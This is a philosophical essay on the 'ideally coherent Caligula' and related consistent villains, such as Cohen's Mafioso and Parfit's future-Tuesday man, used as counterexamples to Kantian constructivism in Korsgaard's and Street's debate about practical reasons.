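# The ideally coherent Caligula: consistent villains as counterexamples to Kantian constructivism

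## What Kantian constructivism claims and how a consistent villain would refute it

The ideally coherent Caligula is an imaginary person who values torturing others for fun above everything else. His values don't conflict with one another or rest on any factual mistake, and he still holds them after reflecting on them. Philosophers use him as a counterexample to Kantian constructivism, the view that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to morality.

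The ideally coherent Caligula is named after the Roman emperor, but the argument doesn't depend on what the real emperor was like. The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented the character, and Sharon Street has since made him a standard case against the Kantian view.

Kantian constructivism, the view Caligula threatens, tries to answer what Christine Korsgaard (1992) calls the normative question: what justifies the claims that morality makes on us? *The Sources of Normativity*, her lectures at the centre of this dispute, separates this question from that of how people came to have moral practices. The satirist Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard allows that this could be a reasonable explanation, but says our commitment to morality would not survive believing it, because we would see no reason to give up what we most want to suit a politician.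 Kantian constructivists argue that anyone who asks for a reason to be moral has already taken on commitments that answer the question, just by dealing in reasons. If they are right, some argument would show even a very cruel person, from premises he already accepts, that he has reason to stop. Caligula is a critic's attempt to imagine someone on whom no such argument could work.

### Reasons and where they come from

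A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, distinguishes it from a motivating reason, which helps to explain what a person does. A person can have a normative reason that does not motivate her. A Harvard course handout on Street's work, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), gives the example of Beth, who is about to eat a bowl of chili. She has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili contains peanuts. Her hunger may explain why she picks up the spoon, but the peanuts are a normative reason to put it down.

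Beth's reason still seems to depend on her wanting to go on living. A categorical reason applies to an agent whatever he wants or values. Moral requirements at least look categorical. For example, a man who makes a promise is obligated to keep it even if he doesn't care about keeping promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Kant objected that earlier moral theories made moral obligations binding on a person only if he had some suitable interest or desire.

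Where such a reason could come from depends largely on whether we value things because they are valuable, or whether they are valuable because we value them. Philosophers call this a Euthyphro question, after Plato's dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Robust realists hold that we value things, when we get it right, because they are valuable. On their view, some truths about reasons hold independently of what anyone values. "Realism" alone is a broader term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as a moral realist anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true; only some accounts add that the facts must be independent of human thought. The argument over Caligula is about this independence. Korsgaard's labels can mislead,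 because she calls her own position "procedural realism". She does so because she thinks moral questions have correct answers, and she reserves "substantive realism" for the view that the answers were there before any procedure for finding them.

Constructivists hold that a consideration is a reason for someone because it passes a test run from within his practical standpoint, which is the whole set of his values and judgements about what he has reason to do. In *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, Hussain makes it a condition on any such theory that a claim holds because the procedure yields it, not the other way round. In Street's version, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, the fact that X is a reason for someone to do Y consists in the fact that the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint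 of his other judgements about reasons.

Caligula is a problem for only some constructivists. John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, used the method to work out principles of justice for citizens who already accept liberal values. Southwood calls such theories local because they explain only some truths about reasons. Korsgaard and Street are global constructivists, at least about reasons for action. They want to explain all such reasons by the constructivist method, so their theories have to cover everyone who values anything, however bad their values are.

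Kantian and Humean constructivists disagree about how much such a test can establish. Kantian constructivists hold that moral reasons follow from the practical standpoint of every possible agent. Guardo describes this as a very strong form of intersubjectivity that falls short of objectivity, because certain moral judgements are true from every standpoint but nothing makes them true independently of standpoints. Humean constructivists hold that an agent's reasons follow from his own contingent values, and they don't guarantee that those reasons will have any moral content. Street thinks that when human beings share reasons, it is because they have similar starting points and a shared human nature. A creature with different starting points could have very different reasons without being mistaken.

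### What coherence requires

A test run from inside a standpoint needs standards, and most parties to the dispute accept at least two.

One requirement is non-contradiction. Someone who judges that he has conclusive reason both to do a thing and not to do it has contradicted himself, and must give up one of the judgements. Beth can have one reason to eat a bowl of chili and another to leave it alone without contradicting herself. But she does contradict herself if she judges that she has conclusive reason to eat it and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life, because the peanuts in it put the two in conflict. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Street proposes asking which judgement is more deeply Beth's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it lies to the centre of her whole web of normative judgements. Presumably Beth would decide not to eat the chili.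 But Caligula's deepest judgements favour cruelty, so the same test would favour cruelty in his case.

The other standard is that an agent must take the necessary means to his ends or else give up the ends. Suppose a man judges that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that getting on a plane is the only way to do it, and that he has no reason to get on a plane. Street thinks that nobody can hold all three judgements in full awareness, and that a man who professed them would only show that he did not really think he had to be in Rome. So she treats the requirement as part of what valuing something is, not as a further value that a person might lack. If the plane is in fact the only way, the man also has a reason, by his own standards, to board it, whether or not he has worked that out. This is why philosophers who imagine a perfectly coherent villain give him full information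 as well as consistent aims.

*Applications in Metaethics* shows a gap in this reasoning by having one person judge another's reasons. Suppose Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome. Then, according to Anna's judgement, Ben has a reason to board the plane. It does not follow that he has one, since Anna may be wrong about Ben. Why should Ben's judgements about himself determine his reasons when Anna's do not? Street replies that the question concerns Ben's reasons, and that Ben is in an important sense to be identified with his strongest and most central values. That may be right, but it is a substantive claim about reasons, and a realist can reject it. A realist can accept both standards as conditions on an orderly mind and still deny that meeting them settles what a man has reason to do.

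Neither standard specifies what anyone's ends should be. Korsgaard accepts the requirement about means, which Kantians call the hypothetical imperative, but she thinks that any creature capable of acting is committed to much more.

### Korsgaard's argument in outline

Kant's categorical imperative tells an agent to act only on principles that he could will to be laws. Korsgaard argues that a free will cannot avoid this demand, because it must have some principle and nothing outside it may supply one. She acknowledges that this argument leaves open the law's domain, meaning what the law ranges over. Someone who treats each desire of the moment as a reason has a law of a sort, and so does an egoist, whose law ranges over the interests of his own life. What she calls the moral law must range over every rational being, and she needs further steps to reach it.

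1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Once someone has done this, the desire alone no longer moves him to act. He needs to see it as a reason.
2. He decides whether it is a reason by consulting his practical identity, a description under which he values himself and finds his life worth living, such as parent, friend or citizen.
3. He can shed many of these descriptions, but he cannot do without any, because then he would have no reasons and could not act. His need for them comes from his humanity, the capacity to set ends and act on reasons. So his particular identities can give him reasons only if he treats his humanity as important in itself.
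4. Anyone who acts for reasons must therefore value his own humanity.
5. Reasons, like the meanings of words, are public and not private property. He must therefore value the humanity of other people too.

"Enlightenment morality is true," Korsgaard declares, already at the fourth step.

Philosophers call this a transcendental argument. It starts from something a person cannot help doing, here acting for reasons, and proceeds to the conditions that make doing it possible. Most moral arguments depend on the listener caring about some particular thing, so a listener who does not care about it can reject them. This one requires only that he care about something, and Caligula cares a great deal about torture. If the argument works, his enthusiasm for torture already commits him to valuing his own humanity, and then his victims'.

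Korsgaard also says that consistency can require a man to admit that his neighbour's desires are reasons for his neighbour, just as his own are for him, but cannot require him to share those reasons. The fifth step therefore rests on the claim that reasons are public. Critics have attacked both this step and the earlier move from particular identities to humanity.

### The counterexample and three ways out of it

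Against all this the critic sets a single imaginary man. The argument is short:

1. If morality follows from every practical standpoint, then no coherent standpoint permits torture for fun.
2. Caligula's standpoint is coherent, and it permits torture for fun.
3. So morality does not follow from every practical standpoint.

The first premise is safe enough, given that morality forbids torturing people for fun. If that prohibition follows from a standpoint that also permits the torture, the standpoint contradicts itself and so is not coherent. The rest of the argument is *modus tollens*, which rejects a claim by denying its consequence. Let C(s) mean that s is a coherent standpoint and P(s) that s permits torture for fun. The Kantian must hold that ∀s (C(s) → ¬P(s)). The critic offers a standpoint c for which C(c) ∧ P(c).

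Because the Kantian claim covers every possible agent, a single counterexample is enough to refute it, even an imaginary one. Actual torturers make poor counterexamples because a Kantian can always reply that they are confused or ill-informed, or have never asked themselves what their reasons rest on. The critic therefore has to stipulate that the villain is not confused, which is why Caligula is described as "ideally coherent". Street holds that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture, but the refutation needs only the weaker claim that nothing in his standpoint rules it out.

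The argument then depends on the second premise, and stipulating that premise does little to support it. The phrase "the largest prime number" sounds like a description of something, but a short proof shows that there is no such number. A Kantian thinks that a coherent Caligula is impossible in the same way, and that Korsgaard's five steps, or some better version of them, are the proof. The critic can reply that if a consistent torturer is possible, one of the steps must be faulty, however plausible each looked. This is a fair way to argue, but a counterexample to a conclusion does not show where the reasoning went wrong, so defenders of the Caligula example have had to go through the Kantian arguments one at a time, looking for the faulty step.

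Three claims cannot all be true: Caligula is coherent, a person has only the reasons that follow from their own practical standpoint, and Caligula has conclusive reason not to torture people. Defenders of each main position therefore have to reject one of them.

Kantian constructivists deny that Caligula is coherent. This is the most attractive reply because it would show that he is wrong by his own standards. It is also the most demanding, because the Kantian has to find an actual inconsistency. Everyone already agrees that Caligula is monstrous, so calling him that does not help.

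Humean constructivists grant that Caligula is coherent and accept that he has reason to torture. This is uncomfortable, but less bad than it sounds, because the claim concerns only Caligula's reasons. The rest of us, starting from our own values, can have excellent reasons to stop him and lock him up. James Lenman, also a Humean, insists that people deliberating together over time must rule out torture for fun, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he regards Caligula's failure as political rather than as a defect in his reflection. Street presents her own view partly as what remains once realism and Kantian constructivism have both failed, so a coherent Caligula supplies half of that argument for her position.

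Robust realists also grant that Caligula is coherent, but they deny that his standpoint determines his reasons. They hold that his victims' agony counts against what he does, whatever he or anyone else values. This keeps the verdict most people want, but realists still face Korsgaard's original objection. She asks how a fact independent of an agent's will could have authority over him, and Caligula, even after perfectly consistent reflection, finds nothing in his own values that would give it that authority.

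## How the coherent Caligula and his relatives are constructed

Kantians, Humeans and realists all draw conclusions from Caligula, so it matters exactly what sort of man the critics have in mind. Related examples feature odd characters who harm nobody. They raise the question of whether a person could value just anything, which Caligula's cruelty tends to hide.

### Gibbard's Caligula

Caligula first appeared in Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), an essay on Korsgaard's lectures. Barros (2019) cites page 145 of the essay in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, a dissertation defending Street's kind of constructivism, and *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* also cites it. Carla Bagnoli, a Kantian constructivist, seems to credit Caligula to Gibbard's 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* in a note to a 2019 article. The mix-up probably arose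 because that book has its own ideally coherent character, an anorexic who would rather starve to death than gain weight.

The essay examines the idea that being moral might simply be what living consistently requires. Caligula is the counterexample. Barros describes him as having only one policy in life, to maximise the suffering of others, and as being perfectly coherent in following it.

The Caligula of later discussions is usually a slightly different man, who values torturing people for fun. He would lose interest if torture began to bore him. Gibbard's Caligula doesn't need to enjoy anything, and he would hand the work over to anyone who could do it more efficiently. He would also have to live rather carefully, staying sober and keeping the army loyal, because a dead or deposed emperor causes no further suffering. Either man will do as a counterexample, provided that he is ideally coherent.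 That phrase covers four stipulations:

- His values don't conflict. Officers of his own guard murdered the real emperor in 41 AD, and one of them was a man he had liked to mock. Someone who wants both to humiliate his guards and to stay alive has a conflict to settle. The imaginary Caligula has settled all such conflicts.
- He is fully informed. He knows how much his victims suffer, and he doesn't believe that they deserve it or that the gods have ordered it.
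- He takes suitable means to his ends.
- His values are stable under reflection. He has thought calmly about whether to go on torturing people, and he goes on.

In his Tanner Lectures, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) suggests that ideal conditions for deciding how to live might include full information, vividly taken in, and an alert, engaged and dispassionate frame of mind. Caligula could fit that description. But Gibbard adds that to call conditions ideal is to plan to trust the judgements people make in them. So someone who would not trust Caligula's judgement under any conditions can accept that he is ideally coherent and still deny that he is well placed to judge.

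Barros points out that hardly any real person is completely coherent, and he thinks this both helps and harms the example. It helps because nobody can dismiss Caligula as confused, so we can ask what else might be wrong with him. It harms because looking for an inconsistency on the other side is one of the main things people do when they disagree about values, and some of our hostility to Caligula may come from a suspicion that he has one. Barros guesses that some of this hostility, but probably not all, would fade if people really believed Caligula was consistent, and says it would take an experiment to find out.

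### A numerical Caligula

Gibbard gives "coherent" a stricter meaning than the one used so far, taken from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Decision theorists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage lay down conditions for consistent choice and prove that anyone who meets them acts as if he had given each possible outcome a numerical value and a probability, and was maximising expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Gibbard remarks that this makes the hedonist Jeremy Bentham right in form, because a consistent agent advances the good on some scale. But the scale need not measure pleasure, and for Caligula it measures other people's pain.

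Suppose Caligula can torture ten prisoners, one prisoner or none, and values these outcomes at 10, 1 and 0. He has to choose between one prisoner for certain and a fair coin toss that gives him ten if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 to him and the certain option is worth 1, so he prefers the toss.

The four textbook conditions for gambles with known probabilities go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and A ≻ B means that he ranks A higher.

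1. Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Every gamble over these outcomes has an expected value for Caligula, and he can compare any two numbers.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. He ranks ten victims above the coin toss and the coin toss above one victim. He also ranks ten victims above one, as he should, since 10 > 5 > 1.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p, greater than 0 and less than 1, at which he is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. For ten victims, one victim and none, the equation is 10p = 1, so p is 0.1. He will trade one certain victim for anything better than a one-in-ten chance of ten.
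4. Independence: if he prefers A to B, he still prefers A when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a jailer will free all the prisoners, whatever Caligula chooses. The coin toss is now worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the single prisoner 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. He still prefers the toss.

Caligula passes because anyone who maximises expected value on a fixed scale meets all four conditions. If we change the sign of every number on his scale, we get a benevolent agent who wants as few people tortured as possible.

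| Option | Value to Caligula | Value to the benevolent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people tortured | 10 | −10 |
| Even chance of ten, otherwise nobody | 5 | −5 |
| One person tortured for certain | 1 | −1 |
| Nobody tortured | 0 | 0 |

The benevolent agent passes every test that Caligula passes. She prefers one certain victim to the coin toss because −1 is greater than −5. Like Caligula, she is indifferent between the single victim and a gamble on ten when the probability is 0.1, and the jailer does not change her ranking either.

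This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Any ranking ≽ can be reversed, so that A ≽* B whenever B ≽ A. The reversed ranking satisfies each of the four conditions exactly when the original does. So any proof from these conditions that Caligula's preferences are inconsistent would also show that the benevolent agent's are.

Gibbard admits that the conditions of classical decision theory are controversial, and he gives an example from Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but lets you pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay less if the revolver held four bullets than if it held only one. According to the orthodox theory, they should pay more. The four-bullet game gives the same chances as a game in two stages, in which you first face three bullets with no way out and then, if you survive, face two bullets and can pay to remove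 both. In either version, paying raises your chance of living from one in three to one in two. Paying in the second stage empties the gun, just as it does in the one-bullet game, and it is surely worth more to remove two bullets than one when either payment empties the gun.

Gibbard sides with the orthodox theory here, but the Caligula example does not depend on it. Rejecting one of the theory's conditions would only weaken the test of coherence, making it easier for Caligula to pass.

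The arithmetic can't refute Korsgaard. The four conditions apply to preferences among outcomes, but the inconsistency she alleges is in what a person takes for granted when he treats any preference as a reason. A ranking of outcomes doesn't represent that, so she could accept every number in the table. But if Caligula is inconsistent, it must be in a sense that decision theory doesn't capture, and the Kantian has to explain what that sense is and why Caligula should care about it.

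The example also doesn't commit Gibbard to thinking that Caligula has good reason to torture people. In the lectures he gives the wrongness of torturing people for fun as an example of a moral truth so clear that it seems pointless to state. He also says that his theory of moral concepts allows any coherent answer to moral questions. These claims are compatible because he thinks that judging what someone ought to do is like making a plan, and that people can plan even for situations they will never face, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March. Presumably Gibbard can plan not to torture anyone if he were Caligula. Caligula's plan is just as coherent, but that gives Gibbard no reason to adopt it.

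### Street's other eccentrics

Street collects characters of this kind in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) and calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. Most of them are harmless. The grass-counter, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, is an intelligent man who earns his living by solving mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The hand-clasper wants to clasp his hands at regular intervals for no further purpose. Philippa Foot had discussed hand-clasping in the 1950s to make the opposite point, that nobody could intelligibly call it a good action without some special background.

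These characters have a precedent in David Hume's claim that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. They are useful because they have no victims. When we say that something is badly wrong with Caligula, it is hard to tell whether we are accusing him of irrationality or just of cruelty. The grass-counter isn't cruel to anyone, so if he still seems to be making a mistake, it must be of another kind. Many people do feel that he is wasting his life, and realists appeal to that feeling.

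Our intuition about the grass-counter may be less reliable than it seems. Most of us probably picture an ordinary man who has somehow ended up counting grass, and assume that he is lonely or once hoped for something better. Such a man has reasons of his own to stop, and we are right to pity him, but he isn't ideally coherent. The grass-counter in the example has no neglected wishes, and the only loss he might feel on his deathbed is over the grass he hadn't counted.

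Everyone's reasons run out somewhere, so it is no special objection to the grass-counter that he has no reason to value counting grass in the first place. In Gibbard's example, a man deciding whether to go out for cigarettes counts the fact that he would enjoy smoking in favour of it, and has no further ground for doing so. Gibbard calls this an intuition about why to do things and thinks nobody can plan without some intuitions of this kind. The grass-counter's justification stops at the grass much as the smoker's stops at enjoyment. The two chains of reasons have the same structure, so if one stops at a better place, the difference must lie in what the two men value.

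### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The eccentric in Street's title comes from Derek Parfit, a realist who used him to argue that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Parfit (1995) describes a man who cares equally about every day of his future except Tuesdays, which he does not care about at all. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday.

Parfit compares this with the common habit of putting off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. He says we have a reason not to postpone the ordeal, since it will be worse, and no reason to postpone it just because it will be further away, since the delay won't make it any less painful or any less ours. Putting an ordeal on a Tuesday doesn't change those things either, though hardly anyone is tempted to defend the Tuesday preference.

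Street defends it by asking for more detail. In a blog reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell reports that she distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. All through Monday he doesn't care about the operation he has booked for the next day, but when Tuesday comes he is horrified. This is close to the version in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the man cares about pain in the normal way while it is Tuesday. But this man is in conflict with himself. His earlier self arranges agony for his Tuesday self to spare his later selves, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement, almost as if a new person took over his body once a week.

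That version is a poor test of ideal coherence. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, cites the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who described consistency as "the adherence throughout to what we have accepted". Every Tuesday the man abandons what he accepted on Monday, so his values are not stable. If he seems irrational, this instability might explain why, without Parfit's claim about the preference itself.

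In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, pain stops bothering him one day in every seven. He still feels it, but with something like the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He knows this about himself, so he doesn't dread Tuesday's pain or regret it. Street argues that Indy is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him vividly. That seems right, because it makes sense to schedule a painful dental appointment for a day when the pain won't bother you.

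Chappell objects that Indy is no longer the man Parfit described. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he would one day notice that pain no longer bothered him and work out that it must be Tuesday. So his indifference doesn't depend on thinking of the day as Tuesday. His pain feels different on that day, and his preferences may just reflect the difference, since it isn't eccentric to prefer having pain when it won't make you suffer.

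Chappell therefore proposes a third reading. This man's psychology is the same all week, and he discounts Tuesday's suffering simply because it falls on a Tuesday. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, the pain is as agonising as it ever is. Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience whatever:

- On Tuesday, the machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by first convincing him that it is Wednesday.
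- On Wednesday, the machine gives him only moderate suffering.

A man who is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays chooses the Tuesday session. Chappell then asks which session Indy would choose. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, only unable to suffer on them. If he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

I find this convincing as a criticism of Street's example. The third man's preference follows a human convention for naming days, and he could change which of his pains mattered by crossing the International Date Line. But he can still be as coherent as Caligula. If he gives a value of 0 to agony on a Tuesday and −1 to mild pain on a Wednesday, he can meet all four of the conditions that Caligula met, and he has no false beliefs and no plans that defeat one another. To Chappell, the preference seems intuitively as irrational as ever. A realist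 can accept that verdict, since he thinks that some preferences are mistaken however well they fit together. Nothing here helps a Kantian show that the man contradicts himself.

Street's defence of Indy also doesn't carry over to Caligula very well. Indy looks better when described in more detail because he turns out not to suffer on Tuesdays. More detail about Caligula would not make his victims suffer less and would probably make him look worse.

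### Could there be such people?

Describing an agent doesn't show that he is possible. There may never have been a human being like Caligula or the grass-counter, but that doesn't help the Kantian, whose claim covers every possible agent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* defends a far-fetched counterexample to Street's own view by pointing out that she can't dismiss merely possible cases either.

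Some cases are hard to imagine, though. Lenman imagines creatures whose temporal parts don't care what happens to one another. It is difficult to see how such a creature could have a project, or even finish a meal. Caligula doesn't raise this problem, because he makes long-term plans and sticks to them.

A more interesting objection starts from how we find out what people value, which is by interpreting what they say and do. Donald Davidson argued that interpretation requires charity. To understand someone at all, we have to find him mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and, in Davidson's phrase, "a lover of the good", all by our own lights. If having values depends on being interpretable in this way, perhaps nobody could count as valuing torture above everything else. Any reading of Caligula that gave him that value would be a bad reading, and we should look for a better one.

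The objection is strongest against the hand-clasper. G. E. M. Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we need to hear what is desirable about it before we can understand him. Suppose the hand-clasper can't tell us this. We might look at his behaviour instead, and find that he turns down jobs that would keep his hands busy and pays a doctor extra to take a plaster cast off early. This shows that he isn't just twitching. But people with compulsions also arrange their lives around them, often while wishing they could stop. So we may not be able to tell from his behaviour alone whether he thinks he has a reason to clasp his hands or merely can't help it.

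I doubt the objection works against Caligula. He agrees with the rest of us about nearly everything, including fire, knives, money and which of his officers he can trust. To be good at torture, he also has to agree with us about what hurts. His choices fit a definite pattern too. If he regularly gives up one certain victim for a one-in-nine chance of ten, but never for a one-in-eleven chance, it would be perverse to insist he secretly wants something else. Cruelty is also a familiar motive, since most people have felt a little of it.

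We can also overrule charity. The paper on indeterminacy describes a diner who judges that he ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup. Charity would incline us to call him undecided, but the paper stipulates that he really does make both judgements. Street would say that he has made neither, because she thinks that some coherence is part of what judging is. Caligula easily meets that requirement, so an interpreter has a much better reason to take him at his word than the diner at his.

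Even if the objection succeeded, it is not clear how much it would help Korsgaard. It would show that we could never recognise anyone as having Caligula's values, but not that anyone who values torture is already committed to valuing humanity, which is what she needs to show. A critic who is worried about the objection can choose a more familiar villain, such as G. A. Cohen's Mafioso, who lives by a code of loyalty and violence that plenty of real people have accepted.

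## Cohen's Mafioso and Korsgaard's reply

The Mafioso comes from G. A. Cohen's *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law* (1996), one of four commentaries published in the book of Korsgaard's lectures. He lives by a code of strength and honour that requires complete loyalty to the mob and complete ruthlessness to everyone else, and he feels bound by it as other people feel bound by morality. When he is tempted to break it, he steels himself and does what he thinks he has to do.

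Suppose the Mafioso's boss orders him to kill an old friend who has talked to the police, and he would much rather let the friend leave town. Caligula never faces this conflict, because he wants to torture people and does so. His case tests whether a set of cruel aims can be consistent, but the Mafioso's is a more specific test of Korsgaard's theory. The Mafioso has a code that restrains his desires, and he seems to have obligations in just the way she describes.

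In her lectures, Korsgaard treats obligation as a reaction to the threat of losing one's identity. Bryan Lueck, in *Kant's Fact of Reason as Source of Normativity*, illustrates this with a professor who considers assigning grades by lot. The professor finds this incompatible with being conscientious in his role, and so he has an obligation not to do it. On this account, the Mafioso likewise has an obligation not to let his friend go, because doing so is incompatible with being a man of honour. Korsgaard calls an obligation unconditional when breaking it would make someone lose a fundamental part of his identity and leave him as good as dead. A Mafioso who spared an informer might well feel as good as dead, even if he faced no retaliation.

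So either the Mafioso really has an obligation to kill his friend, or endorsing a principle and identifying with it is not enough to obligate anyone.

### Laws that their maker can repeal

Cohen opens with two arguments that he finds in Hobbes. The first is that if you make a law, you seem to contradict your own will by denying that it binds you. The second is that you can change a law you made whenever you like, so it seems unable to bind you. Hobbes could use both because he applied them to different people. Citizens must obey laws they have authorised the sovereign to make, while the sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him. In Korsgaard's theory each of us is both citizen and sovereign. Cohen grants that a law you could change may still bind you until you change it, but he thinks "There's not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of."

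Korsgaard herself had explained that, on Hobbes's view, a lawmaker needs the power to impose sanctions. Her department can require its students to take logic partly because it can refuse them a degree, whereas she can only give other people good reasons to take it. Perhaps a person who makes laws for himself also faces a sanction, since he could lose his sense of who he is. But the Mafioso faces the same sanction, so it can't distinguish morality from his code.

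Kant's theory is less exposed to the worry about repeal. For Kant, the moral law comes from reason, which is the same in everyone, and nobody can amend it. A person gives himself this law only in the sense that it comes from his own reason. Korsgaard makes the law depend on practical identity, which varies greatly from person to person. If reason fixes what the law says, the person has little left to make, but if the person fixes it, he could have made the Mafioso's law. Tom O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own* (2013), finds the same dilemma, that making the law is either redundant or arbitrary, in any theory that traces all practical authority to laws we give ourselves.

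Cohen also thinks that some real obligations don't come from identity. He could give nothing to distant people who are dying, believe that this was wrong, and remain entirely himself. He might even think it typical of him. Matthew Wang Downing, in *A Sellarsian 'Self' & Kantian Sources of Obligations*, replies that Cohen's annoyance with himself shows that he rejects his selfishness when he reflects, so his selfishness does threaten the person he takes himself to be. That reply may work for Cohen, but it doesn't help with the Mafioso, who would be disgusted with himself only if he let his friend go.

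### What Korsgaard grants

In her *Reply* (1996), published in the same volume, Korsgaard answers the worry about repeal by arguing that a person can't change his law without changing his mind, and can't change his mind without a reason. Someone whose will changed with every new impulse would have no mind to change, and would just be a place where impulses happened. If the Mafioso swears loyalty in the morning and drops it by lunchtime because he feels like it, he never committed himself to anything.

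This is a decent answer about repeal, but it makes the Mafioso harder to deal with. His pity for his friend may be the sort of passing impulse that a settled will is supposed to withstand, so if self-made laws bind their makers more firmly, he is also more firmly bound by his code to kill.

Korsgaard accepts much of this. She thinks there is a sense in which the Mafioso's obligations are real, "not just psychologically but normatively", because "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". She acknowledges that it would be tidier to call only morally acceptable obligations genuine, and to say that he merely feels obligated.

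Korsgaard thinks the Mafioso should change. If he asked why it matters to be strong and honourable, she says, he would find that it matters only because his own humanity has value. If her other arguments work, this commits him to valuing everyone's humanity, and so to giving up his role as a Mafioso. She adds that the rest of us shouldn't encourage him to resist his urges to tenderness, but should try to get him to see that he can't go on living like this.

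Korsgaard's view of the Mafioso's code is roughly like the view that an unconstitutional statute was law until a court struck it down, rather than never law at all.

There is some reason to think that endorsing a principle is enough to create an obligation. If the Mafioso spares his friend only because he is scared of prison, he has failed by his own standards, and we can see this without sharing his code. And if endorsement is what obligates teachers and friends, it is hard to see why endorsing an immoral principle would not also create an obligation.

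But a man can let himself down without having had an obligation to kill. Let E mean that he endorses the code, K that he kills his friend, and O(…) that he ought to make something the case. We need to distinguish two claims:

- E → O(K): if he endorses the code, he ought to kill his friend.
- O(E → K): he ought not to endorse the code while failing to kill his friend.

The Mafioso can satisfy O(E → K) by giving up the code, just as someone can satisfy the requirement to take the means to his ends by giving up the ends. This requirement is enough to explain what is wrong with the coward, who endorses the code but doesn't live up to it, and it doesn't imply that the Mafioso ought to kill anyone. Korsgaard's claim that he remains bound until he makes another law sounds more like E → O(K), which does imply that he ought to kill, given that he endorses the code.

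Korsgaard could retreat to the weaker claim, but it would have to cover good obligations too. If you promised to help a friend move house, you could then meet the requirement by ceasing to care about promises or about your friend. That seems too easy, and it is very close to Cohen's original complaint. We need something besides your endorsement to explain why you shouldn't escape the obligation that way.

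Lueck argues that a threat can obligate someone only if he wants to avoid what is threatened, even when that is the loss of himself. If so, fear of losing their identities can't give either the Mafioso or the conscientious professor an unconditional obligation.

### How much the reply concedes

J. David Velleman's "Willing the Law" (2004), reprinted in *Self to Self*, argues that Korsgaard has conceded more than a Kantian normally would. Kant held that a wrongdoer is irrational and also that each wrong act is irrational, because the balance of reasons is always against it. Velleman thinks Korsgaard's theory supports only the claim about the wrongdoer. Someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection might weigh his reasons perfectly in every decision and still be irrational to hold on to both goals. Similarly, the Mafioso may do what his reasons favour and yet be irrational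 for having those reasons.

Velleman attributes this to a change in how the theory works. In Kant's version, every choice includes a general principle. To shoot his friend, the Mafioso would have to will, at that moment, a principle of killing, and Kant thinks willing such a principle involves a contradiction, which stands in the way of the act. In Korsgaard's version, the Mafioso may have adopted the principle years ago or got it from his family. He doesn't have to adopt it again to pull the trigger, so the contradiction no longer stands in his way. His humanity gives him reasons to stop being a Mafioso, but stopping takes time, and until he has done so his reasons may favour the killing.

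Velleman doesn't think this excuses the Mafioso. The killing is still morally wrong, even though it is rational for him. Oddly, if the Mafioso suddenly drops his gun and walks away for good, he acts against the balance of his reasons. Velleman calls this an irrational leap to a greater rationality. He also admits that he has no idea whether Korsgaard intended any of this.

Velleman says that his version avoids the usual counterexamples because it allows for hardened villains who have no sufficient reason to act morally on a given occasion. It does avoid those in which the villain is in conflict with himself without knowing it, but not one in which he is ideally coherent. Velleman's Kantian still claims that every immoral identity conflicts with the agent's humanity, and a villain with no such conflict would refute that claim just as he would refute Kant.

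Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin's *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends the orthodox position that moral obligations are inescapable and overriding, and that immorality is always irrational. He thinks Cohen and Velleman both overlook how inadequate reflection contributes to wrongdoing. He also thinks Cohen overstates the difference between Korsgaard and Kant, and that Velleman confuses his own account of agency with Korsgaard's. His response to the Mafioso case draws on an early paper of Korsgaard's, presumably "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), where she argues that a person can have a reason and irrationally fail to respond to it. On this view, the Mafioso had sufficient reason to spare his friend.

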